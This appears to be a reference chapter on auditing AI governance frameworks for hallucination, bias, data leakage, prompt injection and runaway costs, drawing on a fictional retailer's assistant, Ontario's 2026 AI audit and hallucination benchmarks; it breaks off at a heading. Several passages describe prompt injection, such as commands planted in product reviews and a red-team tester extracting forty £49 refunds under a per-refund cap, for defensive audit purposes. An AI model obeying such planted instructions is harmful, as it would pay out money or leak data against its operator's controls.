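# Auditing an AI governance framework against hallucination, bias, data leakage, prompt injection and runaway costs

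## Language-model systems, governance frameworks and the people who check them

An AI governance framework is the set of policies, roles, approval steps, controls and reports through which an organisation manages its use of artificial intelligence. Many of these frameworks now have to cover language-model systems, which are products that a company builds around a large language model. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Auditing the framework means testing whether it controls these products in practice.

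A hallucination is output that the system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. A system is biased if it systematically gives some groups of people worse output or treatment without justification. Data leakage happens when confidential or personal information passes through an AI system to someone not entitled to it. Prompt injection happens when text supplied by a user or hidden in a document or web page makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A runaway cost is usage-based AI spending that exceeds its approved limit before anyone stops it.

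### The parts of a language-model system

An imaginary retailer of household appliances puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant answers customers' typed questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and can pay small refunds.

The retailer rents the model behind the assistant from a provider, sending text through an API (an application programming interface, a standard way for one program to pass instructions and data to another) and getting text back. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to how probable it is given everything that came before. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, so an auditor who tries a question once and sees a correct reply has learned little. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), a guide from an American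 body that sets out principles of internal control, concludes that staff should treat such outputs as claims to validate, not as facts. The provider can also update the model, and the retailer can see little of what changed.

The retailer's software places a system prompt, a page or so of standing instructions, before every conversation. The staff who write it might tell the assistant to be polite, to discuss only the retailer's products and never to refund more than £50 without a colleague's approval. The prompt is plain text, which influences the model strongly but does not bind it as program code binds a payment system. A £50 limit that exists only in the system prompt is therefore a much weaker control than one in the software that pays the refunds.

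The model's training did not include this week's returns policy, so when a question arrives, the software searches the retailer's documents and adds the best-matching passages to the text that goes to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The quality of the answers depends on the search as much as on the model.

Tools let the assistant act. The model cannot open the order database itself, but it can write a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. An agent is an assistant that takes a series of such actions and chooses each step itself.

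The user comes last, and in this case is anyone with a web browser. The user's message is combined with the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the tool results into one text. Markers show where each part came from, but a model can still act on a command in a part that isn't supposed to give commands.

The provider bills for both input and output tokens. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software usually resends the whole conversation each time. If the system prompt and retrieved passages come to 4,000 tokens and each exchange adds 500, call number *n* carries 4,000 + 500*n* input tokens, and the first *n* calls together carry 4,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* + 1). Ten calls use 67,500 input tokens. A hundred calls use 2,925,000, about 43 times as many for ten times the calls. Some providers discount repeated text, which reduces the increase, but the cost of a long conversation still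 rises much faster than its length.

### Where the five failures enter

Suppose a customer writes that a dishwasher arrived damaged six weeks ago and asks whether it can still be returned. If the search misses the page on damaged goods or finds last year's version, the model will most likely still produce a fluent answer, which may give the return period as ninety days when the policy allows thirty. If the model made up the figure, that is a hallucination. If it repeated the figure from an out-of-date page, the model worked as it should and the document store needs fixing, even though the customer sees the same wrong answer.

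COSO points out that bias can come from the model's training data, the base model or the documents it retrieves. At the retailer, it might show up as shorter answers and fewer goodwill refunds for customers who write in imperfect English. Each reply can look reasonable by itself, so someone would have to compare groups of customers to notice the bias.

Data can leak whenever the system has access to more than the user is entitled to see. For example, an order-lookup tool that accepts any order number will give a stranger the buyer's address. Data can also leak without the assistant being involved, as when an employee pastes a customer's complaint file into a public chatbot to get a summary.

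Prompt injection can enter through any text the model receives. A customer might type an instruction to ignore the refund limit. Less obviously, an attacker might write a command for the assistant in a product review on the retailer's own site, which the assistant's search later retrieves for an innocent customer. The harm depends largely on which tools the assistant can use. An assistant that can only write replies will say something embarrassing, but one that can issue refunds may also pay out money it shouldn't.

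Runaway costs come from repeated requests. If the courier's tracking service goes down, for example, the assistant may keep retrying the lookup, sending the growing conversation back to the provider each time. Strangers may also discover that they can use the chat box to write their homework for free.

The five failures are connected. A hidden instruction can cause a data leak or a very large bill, and a control against one failure may be the only protection against another.

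### What a governance framework contains

At the retailer, the framework might consist of an acceptable use policy, an inventory of AI systems, an approval procedure for new ones, a set of controls for each system and a quarterly report to the board. A control is a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure, such as code that rejects any refund above £50, rather than a policy statement such as "We use AI responsibly".

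COSO recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the outcome. The acceptable use policy it recommends would state which data staff may not enter, set expectations for avoiding bias, and identify unfair or illegal uses. COSO also asks organisations to assign responsibility for system prompts, user prompts and retrieval datasets, and to control changes to prompts as strictly as changes to other system settings. Prompt controls are easy to overlook because rewriting a system prompt looks like editing a document, so a company may let a junior employee do it even if it would never let that employee alter its accounting software.

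Banks have a more detailed list to work from. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) divides it into sixteen components, none dedicated to spending. They include permitted use, risk classification, human control, data governance, privacy, vendor risk, cybersecurity, testing, performance monitoring and internal audit.

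None of these measures covers a system that the organisation does not know it has. Shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval, spreads easily because anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, so the inventory is important.

### The three lines

Large organisations commonly divide risk management between three groups. The standard description is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The IIA published a refreshed version, included in its *Statements of Position*, on 8 July 2026 to replace its earlier paper. The core structure has not changed since 2020, according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary from the risk-software company Protecht.

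The first line is management, which owns the risk and runs the controls. In the example, this is the customer-service department and the engineers who build its assistant. They decide what the assistant may do and are accountable when it goes wrong.

Specialist staff form the second line and advise, monitor and challenge management, as Mims (2026) summarises in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The risk function, which is part of this line, might require a security test before any assistant goes live and then check that the customer-service department had one done. For a language-model system, the second line is rarely a single team. Information security will know about prompt injection, the privacy office about leaked data and compliance about discrimination, while finance probably receives the model provider's bill.

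Internal audit is the third line. It tests whether management's controls and the risk function's oversight are effective, and it reports to the board so that neither group can soften its findings. It may advise management but may not make management's decisions. An auditor who designed the retailer's refund control, for example, would later have to judge their own work. If the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties, the IIA calls for safeguards to protect the audit function's independence.

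The border between the risk function and internal audit is less clear in practice than the model implies. Protecht's commentary complains that the IIA's 2026 papers allow auditors a wide range of activities that a mature risk function already performs, and that safeguards do not remove every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. The IIA responds that auditors should be independent without being isolated. *Tone at the Top* (2026), the IIA's newsletter for boards, argues that risks become harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not started coordinating their assurance work or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature arrangement. When responsibility for an assistant's failures is split among four or five teams that don't coordinate,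 the auditor may find that each team assumed another had done the test.

### The published documents behind the frameworks

Organisations seldom need to write a framework from nothing. They can borrow from published documents, which differ a good deal in legal force.

The EU AI Act is binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules depend on an AI system's intended purpose and range from outright bans to few obligations. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes an amendment, agreed in May 2026, that deferred the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The retailer's assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk group, and the main duty under the Act would be to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.

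The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. On 26 July 2024 it added a Generative AI Profile, which covers twelve risk areas and suggests more than two hundred actions.

On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft replacement for its framework, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must use instead of AI under a presidential order of September 2026, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST also notes in the online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references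 to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. An organisation that cites "the NIST framework" for its controls on false or unfair output should therefore state which version it means.

ISO/IEC 42001:2023, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Its annex lists 38 controls. The standard is voluntary, but an accredited body can audit an organisation against it and issue a certificate, which typically lasts three years with a check each year. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not any particular system, so a certificate held by the retailer would not be evidence that its assistant resists prompt injection.

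COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body sponsored by five American associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. Its voluntary February 2026 guidance applies the five components and 17 principles of its 2013 internal control framework to generative AI. Auditors who have tested financial controls will already know the vocabulary.

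The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of security risks from an open-source community of security specialists. It is voluntary and offers no certification. The current edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, is dated 3 August 2026. The compilers tested their experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, according to the project's announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection kept first place.

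The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but they can still have legal effect. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies cite either one in their defence. Customers can also write either one into a contract. The auditor's first job is therefore to find out what the organisation has promised, and to whom.

### Why audit functions are paying attention now

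Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. In Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* (2026), published in September, 83% of audit leaders called AI governance a priority for the year, but only 34% felt confident in their ability to address it. Gartner sells research and advice to these executives, and confidence is not a measure of skill, but modesty is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points.

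The work is also about to get harder, because AI agents can take wrong actions as well as write wrong sentences. In a separate Gartner survey of technology executives, 42% planned to deploy agents within twelve months.

Gartner traces much of the difficulty to poor visibility. A company that builds its own system is fully responsible for it. It sees little of the model underlying a vendor's product, and it has limited control over how staff use public tools or when those tools change. No standard checklist fits all three cases. Gartner advises auditors to start with the inventory of AI systems, which the risk function often keeps, and to check that it is complete before relying on it.

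## What it means for a framework to cover a failure mode

With a complete inventory, an auditor can take one system and one failure and look for anything in the framework that would stop it. A framework covers a failure mode to the extent that it contains a control that would prevent, detect or limit the failure, a named person owns that control, and evidence shows that it works. Coverage also depends on the system and the period, so the retailer's framework might cover data leakage well for the website assistant but not at all for a chatbot that the personnel department started using last week.

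Covering a failure mode takes much more than mentioning it, since a policy can list hallucination among the risks of AI without requiring anyone to act on it. Compliance is also different from coverage, because it means only that people follow the framework's own rules. If those rules are weak, an organisation can follow them fully and still suffer the failure. A certificate may not apply to the system or the failure the auditor is worried about.

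### Design and operation

Financial auditors have long assessed a control's design separately from its operation. *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing American public companies' internal controls over financial reporting, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees those companies' auditors. Under this standard, a control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it runs as designed and the person performing it has that competence and authority.

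The retailer's £50 refund limit could fail in design or in operation. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, the design is weak. If the limit is built into the payment software but an engineer switched it off during the Christmas rush and forgot to turn it back on, the design is fine but the operation failed.

The PCAOB also ranks kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough alone, so an auditor can't rely only on, for example, a questionnaire in which each department confirms that it checks its chatbot's answers. The riskier the control, the more evidence the auditor needs, and tests spread over a longer period provide more evidence. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control may show some deviations.

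The US government uses similar ideas for its own agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, provides a framework for designing, implementing and operating controls in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025).

These ideas transfer badly to language models in one respect. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily sufficient to judge a control's design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a transaction from start to finish, asking questions and inspecting documents. Relying on a walkthrough is reasonable for a rule in ordinary code, since anyone who can read the code can see that it rejects £51. But some controls on language-model systems are themselves models, such as a filter that flags likely attacks in incoming messages. Nobody can tell from the filter's specification how many attacks it will miss, so someone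 has to attack it and count the misses.

### Five levels of coverage

The scale below is this reference's own and comes from no published standard. Each level requires everything in the levels before it.

| Level | What the framework contains | Evidence an auditor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0: absent | Nothing on this failure | A search of the framework and related policies that finds nothing |
| 1: named | The failure, without a workable control | The clause |
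| 2: specified | A control that should work on paper, with an owner | A control description giving the action, the system, the owner and the record it leaves |
| 3: operating | A control that staff or software ran throughout the period | Logs, tickets, approvals and configuration history, with a sample re-performed |
| 4: tested | An operating control that held up against the failure itself | Test results giving the cases tried, the model version, the pass mark and the outcome |

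A planted instruction could, for example, make the retailer's assistant pay out money. If the framework contains nothing about hostile instructions, the level is 0. A sentence such as "assistants must resist prompt injection" raises it to 1. For level 2, the auditor would want a description of specific controls, such as that the payment software rejects any refund above £50 unless a colleague has approved it, the head of payments owns the rule, and the software logs every rejection. For level 3, the auditor would check the configuration history to confirm that nobody had changed the limit during the year, then match a sample of larger refunds to their approvals.

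Level 4 requires red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail. The testers plant commands in product reviews, type others into the chat box, and check whether any money is paid out. Suppose the software blocks every request for £200, but one tester gets the assistant to issue forty refunds of £49, or £1,960 in all. The logs used for level 3 would have shown no fault, because the software worked as described and the description didn't include a cap on the total.

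A control that fails its test does not reach level 4. If it works but falls short of its pass mark, the auditor can leave it at level 3 and report the shortfall. If it hardly works, the design has failed and the level goes back to 1, however good the logs are.

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for generative AI, from a single pass or fail to a set of tolerances for accuracy, data leakage, bias and so on. This seems right for a summarising tool that will always make some errors. But it also lets management choose the tolerances after seeing the results, so the auditor should ask for a record of who set them and when.

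The levels also have to be reached in order. A red-team exercise in March, without logs for the other eleven months, shows only that a control worked in March, so the level stays at 2. A control that the engineers switched on the week before the auditor arrived also stays at 2, because the PCAOB expects a new control to have run long enough for the auditor to test it.

Test results also go out of date. COSO wants organisations to reassess risk before a significant change affects operations, including changes by the vendor. In one of its illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to extract clauses from contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software makes the results worse. The team catches the problem in its quarterly monitoring and restores the old version within 24 hours. Financial auditors may use earlier results to reduce their testing of automated controls in later years.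 That suits a refund limit in code, but not a filter built on a model that the provider can replace. A level 4 result for such a filter should drop to 3 when the model changes, until someone repeats the test.

COSO asks only for enough documentation to show what staff evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. For systems with a significant impact, it also asks for logs of prompts, outputs, system messages and model versions. Without these records, an auditor who finds a bad answer from last June may be unable to tell which model and which instructions produced it.

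### When the level is not obvious

A framework that says only "AI systems must be secure" scores 0 for prompt injection, or 1 if guidance issued under that clause names the attack. The score is low because people interpret a general word like "secure" in terms of the threats they already know, even though a system that obeys an attacker is plainly not secure. For example, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how a provincial agency judged the security of AI tools. The agency's criteria included access management, backups, disaster recovery, encryption, audit logs, risk assessments and outside reports, all of which would apply equally to a payroll system.

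A general clause is more useful if it makes someone responsible for acting on it. Under the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, the province's Chief Information Security Officer must identify appropriate security controls for AI and ensure that they are in place. This clause doesn't specify the controls, so the auditor should ask for the officer's list. The level of coverage depends on what the list contains.

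**A ban without enforcement.** Suppose the retailer forbids staff to paste customer data into public chatbots, but no software stops them. The ban names the failure, and some staff will obey it. But if nobody checks, the retailer cannot tell whether staff are obeying the ban or breaking it unnoticed, so the ban alone stays at level 1. COSO expects procedures to set out how staff carry out a control, who is responsible and how someone tests it. The ban can reach level 2 without blocking software if a named manager reviews the network logs each month and follows up on the findings. The logs would have to show what staff send, not just which sites they visit.

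**A vendor's report that never mentions AI.** Companies that buy software often rely on a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An independent accountant examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. According to an article on Mondaq, a Type 1 report addresses whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report addresses whether they operated effectively.

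A clean Type 2 report is evidence, up to level 3, for the controls it lists in the system it describes. A report that never mentions AI may still help to show that the vendor restricts its own employees' access to the retailer's customer records, but it is not evidence that the vendor's model will ignore a command hidden in a product review. The auditor should read the system description to find out whether the accountant examined the AI feature, then read the exceptions, and then check which controls the vendor expects its customers to run, since buyers easily miss these.

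The quality of the reports varies too. Tim Kindem of the AICPA warns in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that accounting firms may use identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures in SOC 2 engagements for different clients. The AICPA calls such engagements "nonconforming". It tells peer reviewers who see warning signs to compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. An auditor whose organisation has several vendors that use the same accounting firm can make the same comparison with little effort.

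SOC 2 may become more useful here. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. A separate proposal concerns how vendors describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

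The AICPA is also developing a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still being piloted and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, should launch fully in early 2027. Until then, a buyer who wants evidence about prompt injection will usually have to ask the vendor for test results or run the tests itself.

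The retailer's AI framework might contain nothing about spending while its finance department has a policy on cloud bills that also applies to the model provider's invoices. Although the AI framework, read strictly, doesn't cover runaway costs, the auditor should grade the finance control on its merits, because what matters to the retailer is whether someone stops the spending. An auditor who reads only the AI policy will report gaps that other policies already cover.

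The control still has to fit the failure. A monthly budget review may be enough for office supplies, but an agent caught in a loop can exceed its limit long before the month ends. If the AI framework doesn't refer to the finance policy, that omission deserves its own finding, because whoever next rewrites the policy may remove the assistant's only cost control. Ontario's directive handles this better for privacy and security. It states that AI risk management does not replace the province's existing privacy impact assessments and threat risk assessments, so a reader at least knows where to look next.

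### Ontario's framework and the 2026 audit

Ontario's directive took effect on 1 December 2024. Its six principles include that AI systems are reliable and valid, and that their use is safe, secure, protective of privacy and non-discriminatory. Ministries must identify and assess the risks of each use and then apply "risk-based proportional controls", which the directive does not specify.

This is normal for a document at cabinet level, but the details have to be set out somewhere. The province also has a playbook and a workbook to help ministries comply. According to Global News, Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, thought the government had only "high-level principles", which applied directly to ministries. On the scale above, the principles alone put hallucination, bias and data leakage at level 1.

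The Auditor General of Ontario examined how the principles were put into practice between January and November 2025 and published the results on 12 May 2026. The auditors interviewed officials, tested a selection of AI projects against the directive, and reviewed usage statistics and purchasing records. Among other gaps, they found that the responsible ministry had not yet decided who would track an AI project after the steering committee endorsed it.

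#### Buying note-taking tools for doctors

The most detailed findings concern AI scribes, tools that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors for doctors and other health professionals, who could also buy elsewhere. Most of these professionals work outside the ministries and agencies that must follow the directive, but the Auditor General recommended that Supply Ontario apply the directive's principles on bias to future purchases.

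The process had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their tools met certain requirements, including security controls. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls, apart from the two kinds of document below | 63 | 45 |
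| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note templates, languages and similar features | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training, pricing and other business matters | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Accuracy therefore carried 4% of the score and bias controls 2%. The auditors put system security at 11%, not counting the assessments and outside reports. A bidder needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum. A tool that scored zero for accuracy (20 points), bias (10) and system security (63) could still get 437 points. If it also scored zero for the security documents (30), it could still get 407, which is 36 above the pass mark.

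By contrast, a vendor with no presence in Ontario could score at most 530 − 159 = 371 points. It would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

The zeros are hypothetical, but the average approved vendor didn't need these points to pass either. It earned 28 points for accuracy, bias controls and the security documents together, and without those points it would still have passed with 377.

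Supply Ontario did test accuracy. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved tools made errors of some kind:

- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found", when the recordings contained nothing of the sort.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
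- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

This probably falls short of level 4 coverage of hallucination. The evaluators tested the tools for hallucination, which is more than many buyers do, but the control was the purchasing decision, and no accuracy result alone could change it. The remaining protection was guidance telling doctors to review the notes. The tools were not required to make doctors confirm that they had done so, so an auditor would have had no record to inspect.

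Even the accuracy scores may have been too high. Vendors generated their notes offline and signed a statement that nobody had edited them. But a language model can produce a different note each time it processes the same recording, so a vendor could have generated several and submitted the best one unedited. The Auditor General noted this risk but did not report that any vendor had done it.

#### Relying on the vendors' word

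The security and bias checks also relied on vendors' declarations. Bidders had to supply security documents or a timeline for supplying them. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 submitted no outside security report or certification, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. When a vendor submitted a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the evaluators looked at whether it arrived on time and noted any exceptions. They did not check whether it included the controls they would expect for AI risks.

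Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe their processes for addressing bias but not to provide test results. It also accepted their word that they stored and processed data in Canada.

A vendor's declaration is a form of inquiry, which ranks lowest in the PCAOB's list of evidence, and it comes from the party with the most to gain from the answer. It may still have some legal value because a buyer can sue if it is false, but a lawsuit does little for a patient whose records have already leaked.

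The audit found a similar problem with a facial recognition system that Ontario planned to use to verify people's identities online. The directive requires testing on representative data, but the vendor's own 2022 report described its test group of 214 people as "too small". A 2023 test of the system's defence against impostors covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The rule was specific, and the ministry had evidence in its own files that the vendor had not met it, but nobody had challenged the vendor.

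#### Staff use of chatbots

The ministry had approved one chatbot website for government staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which has a feature that keeps what staff type within the government's secure environment. From April to August 2025, it accounted for about 6% of staff use of popular chatbot sites. Even the approved site lost its protection if staff opened it in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government account. The ministry had a real control against data leaks, but it applied to only a small fraction of the activity that could cause them.

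Over the same months, 12,000 staff visited around 400 AI websites. Microsoft's security software scored 244 of the sites at five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe. The ministry could see which sites staff visited, but it had no controls to prevent or detect uploads of health-card numbers or contracts.

The organization had a training course that warned against public AI tools, and the auditors considered it comprehensive. By August 2025, 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed it. Because the course was optional, a compliance check would not have flagged the low completion rate.

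#### The government's replies

The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. It reported that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. The Auditor General had not verified these statements. The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group.

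Of the five recommendations, Supply Ontario accepted four in full and one in part. It refused to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory first stage and the scored second stage together gave them enough. But it agreed to set minimum scores in future so that security and privacy controls receive emphasis.

The minimum scores are probably the more valuable half. The pass mark was 70% of the total, so a bid could have succeeded with a zero on a criterion worth a fifth of the points. With a minimum score, even a criterion worth 4% can exclude a bad tool. But Supply Ontario cited only security and privacy in its reply as the reason for the minimums, and it is not yet clear whether accuracy and bias will have them too.

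Some of the other acceptances are not firm commitments. Supply Ontario has clearly committed to requiring bias test results from vendors in future AI purchases, but it will only "consider" live demonstrations and look into whether tools can feasibly make doctors confirm their review. An auditor following up should record the bias test requirement as a control to test and the other two as intentions.

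#### What the audit left out

The Auditor General examined false output, bias and data leakage, but not prompt injection or runaway costs. The security findings concern unsafe websites, missing vendor documents and data protection, and none deals with instructions hidden in a model's text or audio input.

The audit discusses money in several places, but never the control of runaway usage costs. Its criteria included "due regard for economy" in choosing AI tools, and pricing was one of the business matters in the scribe scores. The auditors also criticised the province's AI strategy for having no overall investment commitment, but that concerns too little planned spending. Ontario may well have had spending limits and defences against injection in 2025, but the audit provides no evidence either way.

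## Hallucination

An auditor has to know what an answer should have been based on before calling it a hallucination. Suppose the retailer's current policy gives customers thirty days to return a dishwasher, or sixty if it arrived damaged. The assistant can mislead a customer in several ways, and each needs a different fix.

| Error | What the customer receives | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Ninety days", a figure in none of the retailer's documents | The model, its instructions or the checks on its answers |
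| Outdated information | Last year's limit, from an old page or the model's training | The document store or the search |
| Faithful repetition of a wrong source | A limit that a colleague mistyped on the current page | The page |
| Omission | "Thirty days", with nothing about damaged goods | The search, the instructions or a completeness check |

All four can cost the customer money, so the auditor should count all of them and keep the counts separate.

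Researchers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes any plausible falsehood. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts only unsupported statements and excludes errors caused by stale training data, failed searches or faulty reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The first paper treats this as a hallucination, but under the narrower definition it would probably be a reasoning error. A vendor can therefore lower its reported hallucination rate by choosing the narrower definition.

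### Why models produce false statements

In its first stage of training, a model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns. It can't predict a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but it does learn what a birthday looks like, so it can produce a plausible date when someone asks.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that writes answers can also be used to judge them, by accepting an answer if the model assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that, leaving out some correction terms, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in judging, when judging is tested on a set that is half valid answers and half errors.

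The proof gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while a blank scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

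Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better.

The argument is about an incentive, with no measurement of how many errors that incentive causes. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, which could presumably reward abstention in its own training regardless of how public leaderboards score it.

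Retrieval helps because the model no longer has to rely on its training for the answer. In tests by Fan and colleagues, web search cut the share of unsupported claims by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from about 60% to about 30%. In the remaining errors, the models often cited a real, relevant source but misreported it. One model wrote that a set of test questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper it cited, the questions had to have answers that do not change over time. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, as the models built on their earlier mistakes, and better search won't fix either this or the misreporting.

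### Error rates in 2026

Models have no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on the task and on the denominator the tester uses. *HalluHard* uses difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models name software packages that do not exist when writing code. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall.

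| Test | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluHard*, with web search | Checkable claims (whole replies for code) | About 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| *The Range Shrinks* | Packages named | 3.63% to 5.02% across five models |
| *The Range Shrinks* | All replies | 2.15% to 3.39% across the same models |
| *AA-Omniscience* | Questions not answered correctly | 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest |

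The first three rows cover models that are no longer the strongest, but the denominators matter more than the models' age. In *The Range Shrinks*, GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per package named and the best rate per reply. It refused 31.51% of the requests, and a refusal counts as a reply without an error.

The same effect is larger in the results from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% wrongly. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, here 21% of the total, so those same wrong answers give a rate of about 57%. The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declined most of the questions.

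Error rates also depend on the choice of questions. In a chart of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 with web browsing had an error rate of about 1%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, had a rate of around 30% with web search in *HalluHard*. Fan and colleagues point out that older tests tend to use topics that are well documented on the web, whereas theirs deliberately includes obscure ones. A retailer's returns policy is obscure by this standard.

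### Invented sources at Deloitte and in court

The Australian government paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) for a report on the country's welfare system, which it published in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and attributed a made-up quote to a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors (Newsday, 2025). Deloitte agreed to a partial refund (Paoli, 2025).

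The revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, according to a Fortune (2025) article on a similar case involving a Deloitte report in Canada. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Even if so, a client who finds one invented quotation in a 237-page report has to check the rest of it.

Courts have imposed heavier consequences. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of invented citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings (Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

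A smaller case in Delaware is more useful to an auditor because it involved a brief that nominally had a reviewer. Three lawyers broke professional rules over the brief, which cited invented authorities, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

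### Controls before anyone reads the answer

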